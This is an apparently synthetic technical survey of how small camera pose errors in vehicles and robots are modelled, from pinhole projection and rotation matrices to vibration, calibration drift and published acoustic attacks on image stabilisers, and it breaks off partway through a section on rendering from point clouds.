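# Camera motion perturbations in autonomous driving and robotics: how they are modelled and why they matter

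## How an onboard camera forms an image and how a small movement changes it

Automated cars, drones and robots carry cameras, and software uses the images to identify objects, locate them and decide how an arm should move next. The results depend on the camera's position and orientation. In some systems, engineers store these values explicitly. Other systems rely on them implicitly, because every training image came from a camera in roughly the same place. A camera motion perturbation is a small difference between a camera's actual position and orientation and those stored in the software or represented in its training images. Researchers mostly study differences of a few centimetres or a few degrees. Such a difference can alter nearly every pixel even when the scene stays the same.

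The geometry behind this is old and exact, but its use in testing neural networks is newer. In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave what they believed to be the first robustness guarantee for a deep perception network against camera movements. The formulas below follow their way of writing the projection.

### The pinhole camera and the six numbers of a pose

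The standard description of a camera leaves out the lens. Light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through one small hole, the camera centre, and lands on a flat image. Put the origin of a coordinate system at that centre, with X pointing right, Y pointing down and Z pointing forward along the viewing direction. Z is then the depth of a point. A point at (X, Y, Z) lands in the image at column u and row v:

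u = fx · X/Z + cx

v = fy · Y/Z + cy

Dividing by Z produces perspective, so an object at twice the distance appears half the size. The other four numbers describe the camera. *Camera Calibration*, part of the documentation for the open-source vision library OpenCV, calls fx and fy the focal lengths in pixel units and (cx, cy) the principal point, which is usually close to the image centre. For example, a 4 mm focal length equals 1,000 pixels on a sensor whose pixels are 0.004 mm wide. These four numbers are the camera's intrinsics, and they form the 3×3 matrix K, with rows (fx, 0, cx), (0, fy, cy) and (0, 0, 1).

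Intrinsics do not depend on the scene, but they scale with the image when it is resized. Shrinking a 1,920-pixel-wide image from the camera with a 1,000-pixel focal length to 224 pixels wide, a common input size for robot policies, reduces the focal length to about 117 pixels. Every shift in this section would shrink by the same factor, but so would every object, so a shift that covers fewer pixels after resizing is still just as large relative to the objects in the image.

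According to OpenCV, all points along one ray through the pinhole land on the same image point. Each image point therefore records the direction of a ray but not depth, and its colour comes from the nearest opaque surface on that ray. Hu and colleagues use this to compute images from a point cloud, a set of coloured 3D points that records the surfaces of a scene. In their method, each pixel takes the colour of the point with the smallest depth among those that fall into it.

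Real lenses also bend straight lines, mostly outwards or inwards from the centre. OpenCV models this distortion with additional coefficients, and software can remove it before any other processing. The formulas here apply to corrected images. Wide-angle cameras need a large correction, and near the edges of the frame an error in it would look somewhat like camera movement.

So far the coordinates have travelled with the camera. To talk about a camera that moves, the scene needs a frame of its own, and the camera needs a pose in that frame. A pose has six numbers. Three give the position t = (tx, ty, tz). The other three give the orientation, for example as an axis and an angle of rotation around it, from which one computes a 3×3 rotation matrix R. The matrix has nine entries, but only three of them are free. To find where a scene point P lands, subtract the camera's position, undo the camera's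 rotation, apply the intrinsics and divide by depth:

(u, v, 1) = K R⁻¹(P − t) / D

where D, the depth, is the third component of R⁻¹(P − t). With R equal to no rotation and t equal to zero, this collapses into the two lines above.

Comparing papers requires checking their conventions. OpenCV's R and t convert scene coordinates into camera coordinates, so t is not the camera's position, and treating it as the position gives shifts in the wrong direction. The forward axis is Z in Hu and colleagues' work, but *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses X, following the custom in aviation.

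A camera's extrinsics are its stored pose relative to the vehicle, the robot or another sensor. Engineers measure them in a calibration procedure. The system is miscalibrated when the stored pose differs from the actual one, which can happen if the camera moves after calibration.

### What the software takes from an image

The effect of a wrong camera pose depends on what a program computes from the image. An image classifier takes the whole image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the type of a traffic sign. It uses no camera geometry, so moving the camera can hurt it only by producing views unlike those in training. A bird's-eye-view (BEV) detector combines the images of several cameras into a map seen from above and locates cars and pedestrians in it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, describe a common design. For each cell of the map, the detector takes 3D points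 at several heights, uses the stored extrinsics to calculate where each point should appear in each image, and samples the image features around that spot. If the camera has turned, the spot is wrong and the map cell receives features from another part of the scene. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, usually gets no extrinsics. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, study policies that take a colour image of the scene, the instruction and the robot's joint state, and output a short run of movements. Such a policy can produce a different movement even when the position of the scene camera is the only thing that has changed. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, found that policies without extrinsics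 often infer the camera's pose from the static background, a shortcut that fails once the camera or the workspace shifts.

### What counts as a perturbation

The perturbation is the difference between the camera's actual and assumed poses, so experimenters can create it in two ways. They can move the camera, in reality or in simulation, and leave the stored extrinsics unchanged, which is what happens on a road. Or they can keep the original images and falsify the stored extrinsics, as Pan and colleagues do. For a BEV detector, both methods produce a mismatch between the calculated position and the correct one, but moving the camera also changes the image, which may affect how well the network recognises objects. Falsifying the extrinsics would have no effect on a classifier, because a classifier doesn't use them.

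Ordinary travel is not a perturbation. A car moving at 30 metres per second carries its camera forward by a metre between two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart, ten times the 10 cm in the example below. But the camera stays in its proper place on the car, and training footage from driving consists of such sequences. *Robust Self-Supervised Extrinsic Self-Calibration* (2023) uses "pose" for the motion of the vehicle and "extrinsics" for where the cameras sit on it. (Here "pose" always means the camera's.) *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* (2025) makes the same separation in a formula for a moving robot. The perturbation is a small rotation ΔR and a small random shift Δt, added to the sensor's intended path at each step to represent effects such as vibration from the terrain or play in the robot's structure.

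It is harder to distinguish a camera that moves on its mount from one that tilts with the whole vehicle. *Virtual Inverse Perspective Mapping for Simultaneous Pose and Motion Estimation* (2023) points out that careful calibration in advance is not enough to know a camera's pose relative to the ground, because braking, acceleration and uneven road keep changing it. When a car's nose dips by one degree under braking, the camera's extrinsics relative to the body are still correct, but its pose relative to the road is off by a degree. When a bracket slips by one degree, both are wrong, and so is the relation between that camera and every other sensor on the car.

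A front camera can tilt down because the whole vehicle body has pitched forward or because the camera's bracket has slipped. Its image looks almost the same in both cases, since the same tilt raises the horizon by the same amount. When the body pitches, the horizon also falls in the rear camera's image and tilts in those of the side cameras, whereas a slipped bracket leaves the other images unchanged. Either movement causes errors in software that assumes a flat road at a fixed angle to the camera. A system that only relates its sensors to one another is affected only by the slipped bracket.

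The tilt can also enter the stored calibration values. *A 2.5D Vehicle Odometry Estimation for Vision Applications* (2021) explains that cameras are usually calibrated against the road plane under the four wheels, assuming a standard suspension height. If the car is heavily loaded during this calibration, the stored values will include the effect of the load. Once the car is unloaded, those values will be wrong even though the camera has not moved on its mount.

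Camera movement also differs from the pixel noise studied in most research on the reliability of neural networks. That research lets each pixel change independently by up to a small amount and asks whether any such pattern can change the network's answer. Hu and colleagues describe this kind of noise as exploiting a weakness inside the model, and camera movement as an uncertainty in how the image was formed. If a white lane marking shifts sideways in the image by more than its own width, pixels that were nearly white become nearly black, a far larger change than a noise limit would allow. Yet the pixels do not change independently, because the six numbers that describe the camera's movement determine all the changes. Durand and colleagues point out that a noise limit high enough to cover the shifted image would also cover an enormous number of images that no camera position could produce,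 and that a guarantee for all of them would be unattainable.

### The six movements, one axis at a time

Any small change of pose is a combination of six simple ones, three shifts and three rotations. Robot engineers have long needed to know what each does to an image, since they steer arms by watching how points move in the picture. Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke (2016), in *Visual Servoing*, give the answer as a 2×6 matrix, which they call the interaction matrix. Write x = X/Z and y = Y/Z for the position of an image point, measured from the principal point and divided by the focal length. Their matrix relates speeds, but for small movements it also gives the displacements, with rotation angles θ in radians:

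change in x ≈ −tx/Z + x·tz/Z + x·y·θx − (1 + x²)·θy + y·θz

change in y ≈ −ty/Z + y·tz/Z + (1 + y²)·θx − x·y·θy − x·θz

Multiplying by the focal length converts the result to pixels. Depth Z divides every translation term but does not appear in the rotation terms, and most of the rest of this section follows from that difference. Hu and colleagues give the exact projection for each movement, and their names for the movements (Tx, Ty, Tz, Rx, Ry, Rz) have become convenient labels.

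**Sideways shift (Tx).** When the camera moves right, everything in the image moves left by f·tx/Z pixels. Points at the same depth move by the same amount wherever they are in the frame. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a shift of 10 cm, a point at 10 m moves by 10 pixels and a point at 50 m moves by 2 pixels.

**Vertical shift (Ty).** A vertical shift acts like a horizontal one, but moves the scene vertically in the image. When the camera moves down, the scene moves up, and nearby objects move the most.

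**Forward shift (Tz).** The point straight ahead stays fixed and everything else spreads outwards from it. Distances from the principal point grow by the factor Z/(Z − tz). A 10 cm move enlarges an object at 10 m by about 1%, so a car 200 pixels wide becomes 202 pixels wide. An object at 50 m grows by only 0.2%. A forward move therefore differs from a zoom, which would enlarge both by the same factor. Durand and colleagues observe the same difference for a single flat surface such as the road, whose depth changes from one image row to the next.

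When the camera pitches up (rotation Rx), the scene moves down in the image. For focal length f and pitch angle θ, the shift is f·tan θ at the image centre and grows towards the upper and lower edges.

**Yaw (Ry).** When the camera turns right, the scene shifts left in the image. A one-degree turn shifts the centre by 1,000·tan 1°, or about 17.5 pixels, whether the object there is 5 m or 5 km away. Away from the centre, the shift grows by a factor of 1 + x², reaching 33 or 34 pixels at the left and right edges of a 1,920-pixel-wide image. The x·y term adds a small vertical shift that stretches one side of the image and squeezes the other, so a square sign facing the camera looks slightly trapezoidal. Sliding the whole image sideways by 17.5 pixels therefore approximates a one-degree yaw fairly well in the middle of the frame but poorly near the edge. Durand and colleagues give the exact mapping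 from old pixels to new ones for yaw. It depends only on the angle and the camera intrinsics, so it holds for scenes of any shape.

**Roll (Rz).** Turn the camera clockwise around its viewing direction and the picture turns anticlockwise by the same angle. This is a plain two-dimensional rotation about the principal point. The centre does not move, and a point 500 pixels away from it moves by about 8.7 pixels per degree. (Anyone working from Hu and colleagues' appendix should know that its separate line for roll has a plus sign where their general formula gives a minus: the second coordinate is fy(cos θ·Y − sin θ·X)/Z + cy.)

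The table gives exact shifts for four points seen by the 1,000-pixel camera, all of them at the height of the image centre.

| Camera movement | Centre, 10 m away | Centre, 50 m away | 500 px right of centre, 10 m deep | 500 px right of centre, 50 m deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm to the right (Tx) | 10 px left | 2 px left | 10 px left | 2 px left |
| 10 cm down (Ty) | 10 px up | 2 px up | 10 px up | 2 px up |
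| 10 cm forward (Tz) | none | none | 5.1 px right | 1.0 px right |
| 1° up (Rx, pitch) | 17.5 px down | 17.5 px down | 17.5 px down | 17.5 px down |
| 1° to the right (Ry, yaw) | 17.5 px left | 17.5 px left | 21.6 px left | 21.6 px left |
| 1° clockwise (Rz, roll) | none | none | 8.7 px up | 8.7 px up |

Whether shifts or rotations matter more depends on how far away the objects are. At the image centre, a sideways shift t and a yaw θ displace a point equally when its depth is t/tan θ, which is 5.7 m for 10 cm and 1°. Rotation has the larger effect on points beyond that depth. At 50 m, the camera would have to move 87 cm sideways to match one degree of yaw. A driving camera looks mostly at things tens of metres away, so small rotations should concern engineers far more than small shifts. Shifts matter more on a robot arm, where the camera is close to the objects. Hu and colleagues held an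 arm's camera 35 to 45 cm from the objects it had to recognise. At 40 cm, moving the example camera 1 cm sideways would shift its image by 25 pixels, more than one degree of yaw would.

Real movements combine the six kinds of motion, and their effects on the image can cancel. Suppose the camera moves 10 cm to the right and also turns 0.57° to the left. A car 10 m ahead stays at the same place in the image, because the shift moves it 10 pixels left and the rotation moves it 10 pixels right. A building 50 m away moves 8 pixels to the right, but a check based only on the car would miss the camera's movement.

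Only experiments can show how much a camera movement degrades a network's predictions, because these pixel counts don't measure that. A classifier may still work after a shift of 20 pixels but fail after a rotation of two degrees, or the reverse.

### Parallax, hidden surfaces and the edge of the frame

Parallax is the difference in how far near and far objects shift in the image when a camera changes position. In the sideways example, the near object shifts 10 pixels and the far one 2, so the parallax is 8 pixels. A camera that only rotates produces no parallax because the same rays of light form every view. An exact mapping called a homography can therefore convert any view into any other where the two overlap. When the camera changes position, a homography is exact only if the scene is a single flat surface. Otherwise, a program needs the depth of every point to predict the new image from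 the old one.

Knowing depth is not quite enough to predict the new image either, because parallax changes what is visible. Suppose a post stands 10 m from the camera, with a wall behind it 50 m from the camera. If the camera moves 10 cm to the right, the post shifts 10 pixels to the left in the image and the wall shifts 2. A strip of wall 8 pixels wide therefore appears to the right of the post, and a strip of the same width disappears to its left. Each strip covers 40 cm of the wall, which is wide enough to hide or reveal much of a pedestrian. No processing of the first image can recover the newly visible strip, because no light from it reached the sensor. *Integrating Motion into Vision Models for Better Visual Prediction* (2019) avoids this problem by treating the movement of a camera on a motorised turret as pure rotation, although the camera also shifted slightly. The paper states that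 this simplification ignores cases such as moving past a corner and seeing what lies behind it.

Changes in occlusion often matter little when the camera moves by centimetres and the scene is distant. They matter more when something stands close to the lens or when the object of interest is already partly hidden. On a tabletop full of objects 40 cm away, occlusion changes with every centimetre of movement.

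Rotation loses content at the border of the image. If the example camera yaws one degree to the right, a strip about 34 pixels wide leaves the frame on the left and a new strip enters on the right. A real camera records the new strip, but a test that imitates the movement by warping a stored picture has no pixels to fill it. Durand and colleagues describe the usual workarounds, which are to fill the gap with black or grey, repeat the last row of pixels, or mirror the image at its border. They acknowledge that all of these add artificial signal, and that padding differs from a true change of viewpoint with its occlusions. If a network fails such a test, the black border may have caused the failure, so the tester has to check whether it did.

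*A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (2024) uses a coarser approximation, scaling and shifting the flat images to imitate differences between vehicles' cameras. Shifting approximates a slight pitch or yaw near the centre of the frame. Scaling matches a change of focal length, or a forward movement in a scene where everything is equally far away. Neither produces parallax, so these tests give some indication of sensitivity to displaced images in general but are less informative about the effect of moving a camera by a given number of centimetres.

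### Movement while the image is being taken

So far, the camera has been stationary, with a slightly wrong pose. On a shaking mount, it also moves while it takes the picture, which adds two effects that a single pose cannot describe.

If the camera moves during the exposure, while the sensor is collecting light, each pixel averages the light from all the directions it sweeps across, and the image blurs along the direction of movement. The formulas above give the length of the blur. For example, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels that yaws at 30° per second during a 10-millisecond exposure turns by 0.3°, which blurs the centre of the image over about 5 pixels. Rotation blurs objects at all depths equally, while translation blurs near objects most.

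Motion blur occurs even when the camera is firmly mounted. A camera looking out of the side of a car at 30 metres per second travels 30 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure, enough to smear a sign 10 m away over 30 pixels and a house 50 m away over 6. The 2024 BEV framework therefore treats motion blur as natural and unavoidable in driving, and tests for it separately. It fixes the size of the blur and searches for the angle and direction that most degrade a detector's performance. Researchers who want to study changes of perspective in isolation try to remove blur first. The turret project recorded 120 frames per second for that purpose, because a high frame rate limits the exposure time of each frame.

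The second effect comes from the way most sensors read out an image. A global shutter exposes all pixels at once, whereas a rolling shutter exposes and reads the rows one after another. According to *Rolling Shutter Relative Pose Estimation Made Practical* (2026), the time from the first row to the last is typically 15 to 30 milliseconds in consumer sensors, including those on drones. If the camera moves during that time, each row has a slightly different viewpoint, so the pinhole formula with one pose no longer fits the whole image.

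The size of the distortion depends on the time per row, which *Minimal Solvers for Full DoF Motion Estimation from Asynchronous Tracks* (2025) gives as the readout time divided by the number of rows. For 1,080 rows read in 20 milliseconds, it is about 19 microseconds. If the camera again yaws at 30° per second, it turns by 0.6° between the top row and the bottom row. A vertical pole as tall as the picture then appears to lean, with its bottom 10 pixels to the side of its top. A vibration at 100 cycles per second would complete two full swings during the same readout and bend the pole into a wave. The distortion in real footage can be much larger. One pair of test images in *Rolling Shutter Relative Pose Estimation Made Practical* comes from a camera that turned by about 8.5° during each readout, equivalent to a displacement of some 150 pixels in the example camera.

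Blur and rolling-shutter distortion are independent. Although a very short exposure in bright sunlight removes the blur, the sensor still captures its rows one after another at the same rate, so the pole appears sharp but leaning.

Cars have this problem too. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that the cameras and laser scanners on automated vehicles typically work in rolling-shutter mode, and that modelling this is essential at the speeds involved. At 30 metres per second, a car advances 60 cm during a 20-millisecond readout. In a side-facing camera, a post 10 m away then leans by 60 pixels over the full height of the image, and one 50 m away leans by 12. The paper's simulator lets the camera pose change at constant velocity during the readout, so it needs twelve numbers per image instead of six, to cover both the pose and the rate at which each part of it changes.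 This is a good approximation for steady travel but not for a fast vibration, whose velocity reverses before the readout is over.

Software can correct part of the distortion if the camera's motion is known, for example from an inertial sensor. The system in *FAST-LIVO-RS* (2026) tracks a device's movement with a laser scanner, an inertial sensor and a rolling-shutter camera. It remaps each row of the image to the viewpoint at the end of the readout, which removes most of the skew caused by rotation. Black areas remain at the border, where the corrected image covers directions the camera did not record. According to *Rolling Shutter Relative Pose Estimation Made Practical*, uncorrected distortion systematically biases estimates of camera motion made from such images. The bias grows with camera speed and readout time, and in severe cases it ruins the 3D reconstruction.

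The projection formulas of Hu and colleagues and of Durand and colleagues both assign one pose to the whole image. Any guarantee built on them therefore holds only if the camera moves too little during a single exposure and readout to matter. This includes a camera that has come to rest in the wrong place, but not one that is still shaking hard when it takes the picture.

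## What moves an onboard camera, and by how much

The projection formulas convert any change in camera pose into a pixel shift, but they don't specify which changes to expect on a working vehicle. Few measurements have been published, and many of the angles in the literature are values researchers chose for simulations.

How long a disturbance lasts matters as well as its size. If a mechanic refits a camera one degree off, every image has the same error until someone recalibrates the system. A vibrating camera may point one degree too high in one frame and one degree too low in the next. Averaging over several frames reduces the error from vibration but not the error from the refit.

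### Knocks, repairs and loosened mounts

A camera's pose can change suddenly when the car is knocked in a car park, when a repair takes the camera off its bracket, or when the windscreen in front of it is replaced. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration faults as abrupt when a shock or repair causes them and gradual when ageing or vibration does. *FastCal* (2019) lists accidental bumps among the causes on robots. An offset can last a long time because, according to the same paper, calibration values generally stay fixed for a robot's lifetime once it is in the field.

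If a camera bracket sits on two screws 5 cm apart and one end has 0.5 mm of play, the camera can tilt by 0.57°, while a lens 5 cm from the pivot moves by only 0.5 mm. This is a geometric estimate, not a measurement, but it explains why a loose bracket mainly causes rotation.

Three camera entries in the taxonomy of Possenti and colleagues involve movement or a failure to suppress it:

- **Mechanical instability:** vibration or a loosened mount makes the camera's pitch and roll vary during the drive. The taxonomy lists this as an environmental fault.
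- **Extrinsic misalignment:** vibration shifts the pose of one sensor relative to another, which is a calibration fault.
- **Broken vibration reduction:** the system that should steady the image fails and leaves it blurred or out of focus. This is a hardware fault.

One loose bracket can cause two faults: the camera's pose varies while the bracket shakes, and the stored pose is wrong after it settles. The taxonomy describes the mechanisms but gives no angles. Its accompanying software simulates the faults at up to four levels of severity, from mild to extreme, but Possenti and colleagues state that they have not calibrated these levels against measurements of degraded sensors.

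### Slow drift and the half-degree figure

Gradual changes are harder to notice because the system keeps running while its sensors slowly drift out of alignment with one another. Moravec and Šára (2024), in *Online Camera-LiDAR Calibration Monitoring and Rotational Drift Tracking*, write that dynamic forces, thermal expansion and minor accidents may change the poses of sensors on a vehicle's body. (LiDAR is a laser scanner that measures distances.) *Efficient Extrinsic Calibration of Multi-Sensor 3D LiDAR Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) adds wear and tear, changing loads, and wind that turns a sensor sideways, though the wind affects scanners in the open air and not a camera behind a windscreen.

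Heat is a common explanation for camera drift, although the taxonomy of Possenti and colleagues lists thermal expansion drift only for LiDAR and radar. A rough calculation suggests that heating a small metal bracket causes little drift. A 10 cm aluminium strut grows by a little over 0.1 mm when it warms by 50 °C. In the extreme case where a second strut 5 cm away stayed cold, a camera mounted on top of the two would tilt by about 0.13°. Plastic expands several times as much as aluminium, and a large body panel could bend more.

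Even so, half a degree is cited as a realistic amount of drift. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting objects with cameras and LiDAR together, describes 0.5° as "commonly observed in real-world deployments". It cites *Automatic Online Calibration of Cameras and Lasers* (Levinson and Thrun, 2013), which presents a way to detect and correct miscalibration while a vehicle is moving. According to that paper's abstract, the method detected a miscalibration within one second of the error exceeding 0.25° or 10 cm, and tracked rotational drift with a mean error of 0.10°. These numbers measure the method's performance, not how far cameras drift in use, so they don't support the claim that 0.5° is common. Levinson and Thrun changed the six pose values at random to find out what a wrong calibration looks like in the data, so those errors were artificial too.

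Narayanan and colleagues also give a wider range, 0.5 to 2° over time in deployed systems, citing the 2013 paper again and a 2019 article by Hughes and others on the thermal calibration of cameras. Heat is only one cause of drift, so even a careful thermal measurement could not establish a range for deployed systems in general. Half a degree is plausible, as the bracket with 0.5 mm of play shows, but the 2013 paper gives no reason to treat it as typical.

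### Movement from one frame to the next

A car's body tilts for as long as the car brakes, and each footfall of a walking robot jolts its camera. Engines, rough roads and drone rotors cause faster motion. A slightly unbalanced rotor at 6,000 revolutions per minute shakes the camera 100 times a second, the same rate as the vibration that made the pole look bent in the rolling-shutter example.

*High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (Jiang, Holzel and colleagues, 2026) shows how one camera on a car rotated relative to another 1.2 m away during a highway recording. The relative roll, pitch and yaw all changed in every frame. The software estimated these angles from the images alone, using all the pixels.

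The recording is limited as evidence. The paper plots the angles in degrees, but its text gives no amplitude, only the statement that they "vary significantly". No second instrument checked the estimates, so some of the variation could be estimation error. All the authors work for NODAR, which makes stereo cameras and the calibration software behind the plot, so they have a commercial interest in showing that a single factory calibration is not enough. The paper uses the highway plot as motivation, and its own depth measurements come from two cameras 15 cm apart on a tripod.

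The plot also shows only how the cameras move relative to each other, so it leaves out any tilt of the whole car. A change in the plotted angles means the structure between the cameras has bent or twisted, or a mount has moved.

Other calibration research, such as *SensorX2car* (2023), assumes that a camera's extrinsics stay constant over a short period. *SensorX2car* estimates the camera's orientation relative to the car and uses the steadiness of its estimates to judge their quality. It outputs a value once the estimates from 100 frames have a standard deviation below 0.005 radians (about 0.29°), so it would treat smaller vibrations as estimation noise. That is reasonable for finding the average pose, but a stereo system has to match two images from the same instant, and the average doesn't help when the cameras have just rotated a few hundredths of a degree relative to each other.

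### Why a long rig bends more

Jiang and colleagues compare a stereo rig to a beam that is rigid at one end and has a force pressing on the other. The standard formula for the angle at the free end is

θ = F·L² / (2·E·I)

where F is the force, L the length, E the stiffness of the material and I a number that depends on the size and shape of the cross-section. Because the length enters as a square, a beam ten times as long bends through an angle 100 times as large. A 1 m rig is therefore 100 times as sensitive to a given force as a 10 cm rig.

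The comparison assumes the same force, material and thickness, but an engineer designing a longer bar would not keep them all the same. In a solid round bar, I grows with the fourth power of the diameter, so making the bar 3.2 times as thick cancels the factor of 100. A longer, thicker bar is also heavier, so road vibration acts on it with more force, which offsets some of the added stiffness. If two cameras are bolted to a car roof, their relative movement depends on how the roof bends, not on the bending of a free beam. The argument is good evidence that long rigs need more care, but the factor of 100 applies only to the idealised beam.

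Engineers accept the bending because a wider separation gives finer depth. If the angle between the cameras is wrong by δ radians, the depth of an object at distance z is wrong by about

Δz = z²·δ / B

where B is the distance between the cameras. For the same force on the same kind of bar, δ grows with B², so the uncorrected depth error grows only in proportion to B. The 1 m rig then has ten times the depth error of the 10 cm rig, not 100 times. With the cameras 1.2 m apart, a relative yaw error of 0.01° puts an object at 50 m about 36 cm too near or too far. In a single image from the example camera, the same 0.01° shifts the scene by less than a fifth of a pixel. A vibration that spoils stereo depth may therefore have no visible effect on a classifier.

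### Deliberate interference

Someone who can reach a camera can turn it by hand or loosen its bracket. This leaves a lasting offset, as a knock does, but the person chooses its direction and size.

Sound can disturb a camera through its image stabiliser, which uses a small motion sensor to detect movement and shifts the lens or image chip to cancel it. Sound at the sensor's resonant frequency produces false readings, so the stabiliser corrects for movement that never happened. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) traces this attack to Poltergeist, a 2021 project that reported a success rate of nearly 100% against popular object detectors.

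*TPatch* (2024) tested a combination of sound and a printed patch on real hardware indoors. With the sound off, three classifiers correctly recognised a computer mouse next to the patch. With the sound on, their top prediction changed to "traffic light". In-car music, road noise and horns, played at 110 decibels from 5 cm away, changed neither the images nor the motion sensor's readings, because their frequencies are far below the sensor's resonant frequency.

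Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues found an effect at low frequencies on a webcam with no stabiliser. They fixed the webcam rigidly to a loudspeaker, filmed 100 photographs on a monitor and ran a standard object detector on the video. In two narrow frequency bands, the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 fell by nearly 10%. They suspect that the light autofocus lens was moving. The loudspeaker shook the camera through the mount, so the experiment doesn't show whether sound travelling through air would have the same effect from a distance. The direct contact may also explain why they found an effect at low frequencies and TPatch did not.

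*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) uses simulated blur to attack software that follows objects through a video, with limits based on hardware data from Poltergeist. It states that stabilisers typically reach the end of their travel when the image shifts by 1 to 3% of its width. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, that is 19 to 58 pixels, the same shift that a yaw of 1.1 to 3.3° would cause at the centre of the example camera's image. The simulated blur gives objects a double edge because a swinging lens spends most of the exposure near the ends of its swing, where it moves slowest. Ordinary vibration would produce the same double edge if it completed a full swing during the exposure.

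A gimbal is a motorised mount that turns the whole camera to keep it steady, so false motion readings make it change the camera's actual orientation. *Banshee* (2026), on sound attacks against gimbal-stabilised tracking, describes much larger motion than typical blur and reports that attacks succeed less often when software limits how fast the gimbal can turn. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, describes acoustic and electromagnetic attacks on motion sensors as having limited real-world feasibility. False motion readings don't affect a camera without a stabiliser or gimbal, so only direct shaking of its mount or lens can disturb it.

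### What a realistic test would move

Tests of calibration software often use errors far larger than the estimates above. *Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization* (2026) simulates drift by changing the true camera pose at random by up to 5° and 0.5 m. These limits equal the bounds of the method's noise filter, so they reflect the range the method can handle. A camera that moved half a metre on a real car would have come off its bracket. *Temporal and Spatial Online Integrated Calibration for Camera and LiDAR* (2022) adds 2° on all three axes at once, with random signs, for a total rotation of about 3.5°. Narayanan and colleagues combine 0.5° with 5 cm and 1° with 10 cm. A camera would have to turn about a pivot 5.7 m away to move 10 cm per degree. Such values can show where software fails, but a realistic bracket fault would combine one degree with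 about a millimetre.

The causes also differ in which cameras they move and for how long:

| Cause | Main movement | Cameras affected | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock or bad refit | Any rotation, with a shift of millimetres | Usually one | Constant for the whole drive |
| Heavy load | Pitch and height | All, along with the other sensors | Constant for the whole drive |
| Braking | Pitch | All, along with the other sensors | Lasts as long as the braking |
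| Heat or ageing | Small rotations | Each by a different amount | Hours to years |
| Road or engine vibration | Roll, pitch and yaw | Partly together, partly separately | New values in every frame |

Pitch is especially important on cars because loading, braking and loose mounts all cause it. The highway recording is a reason to include roll and yaw as well. When the whole body tilts, the cameras shift more than they would if only their brackets tilted. For example, a camera 1.5 m ahead of the car's pitch axis moves up or down by 2.6 cm per degree.

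A test can step through 0.1°, 0.25°, 0.5°, 1° and 2° and report where performance starts to fall, since any single radius is hard to defend without a measured distribution of angles. The smallest steps matter because Levinson and Thrun showed detection only for errors above 0.25°, so smaller errors could go unnoticed for a long time. The largest step would cover a camera that was carelessly refitted.

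Adding independent random errors to each camera simulates loose brackets, but not a heavily loaded car, where all the cameras move together with the body. *A 2.5D Vehicle Odometry Estimation for Vision Applications* treats a change in suspension as one rotation and one shift of the vehicle, and removes both from every camera's calibration. A test of body tilt should likewise apply one movement to all the cameras and the LiDAR. Narayanan and colleagues moved the cameras but kept the LiDAR fixed, which simulates only a fault in the camera mounts.

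A test of a robot arm that works within half a metre of its camera also needs camera shifts of a centimetre or more. When someone moves a tripod beside the table and puts it back, the camera can easily end up that far from its old position.

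## Describing camera motion mathematically

A test that turns the camera by an angle such as 1° must also specify the axis of rotation, whether the camera may shift at the same time, and how to compute the image from the new pose. The 2022 model by Hu and colleagues provides a notation for these details, representing any camera movement as six numbers and using them to compute an image of a known 3D scene.

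### From six numbers to a rotation matrix

The model represents a camera movement as one vector, α = (θ, t). Here t = (tx, ty, tz) is the shift in metres along the camera's original axes, and θ = (θ1, θ2, θ3) is a rotation vector, whose direction is the axis of the turn and whose length is the angle in radians. For example, a one-degree yaw to the right is θ = (0, 0.01745, 0), and θ = (0.01, 0.01, 0) is a single turn of 0.0141 radians, or 0.81°, around an axis halfway between the pitch and yaw axes.

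To apply the turn to scene points, the model needs a rotation matrix. The first step writes the three numbers into a 3×3 matrix, θ^, with rows

(0, −θ3, θ2)

(θ3, 0, −θ1)

(−θ2, θ1, 0)

Multiplying a point by θ^ gives the direction in which the point starts to move when the turn begins. A very small part of the turn, one n-th of it, is therefore almost exactly I + θ^/n, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. Making n such turns in a row and letting n grow without limit produces the matrix exponential:

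R = exp(θ^) = I + θ^ + (θ^)²/2 + (θ^)³/6 + …

Nobody has to add up the series, because the powers of the matrix repeat in a cycle. If N is the same kind of matrix for an axis of length one, and θ is the angle, then

R = I + sin θ · N + (1 − cos θ) · N²

Keeping only I + θ^ gives the small-movement formulas in the first section. For a one-degree turn, dropping the other terms changes each entry of the matrix by at most about 0.00015.

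Durand and colleagues instead build R by multiplying separate matrices for roll, pitch and yaw. The two descriptions agree when the camera turns around only one of these axes. When it pitches and yaws by 1° each, they differ by a roll of roughly 0.009°, which is negligible. At 10° each, the difference is almost 0.9°, so "10° of pitch and yaw" may mean different poses in different papers.

### How the nearest point decides a pixel's colour

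The scene is a point cloud V. For each point P, the projection formula in the first section gives an image position ρ(P, α) and a depth D(P, α). Rounding the position down to whole numbers gives the pixel that the point falls into. When several points fall into the same pixel, the one with the smallest depth wins:

colour of pixel (r, s) = colour of P*, where P* has the smallest D(P, α) among all points with ⌊ρ(P, α)⌋ = (r, s)

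Graphics programmers call this rule z-buffering. Hu and colleagues write the resulting image as O(V, α) or as φ(x, α), where x is the image from the original pose. The second notation includes only the original image and the movement, but the computation always uses V because x contains no depth.

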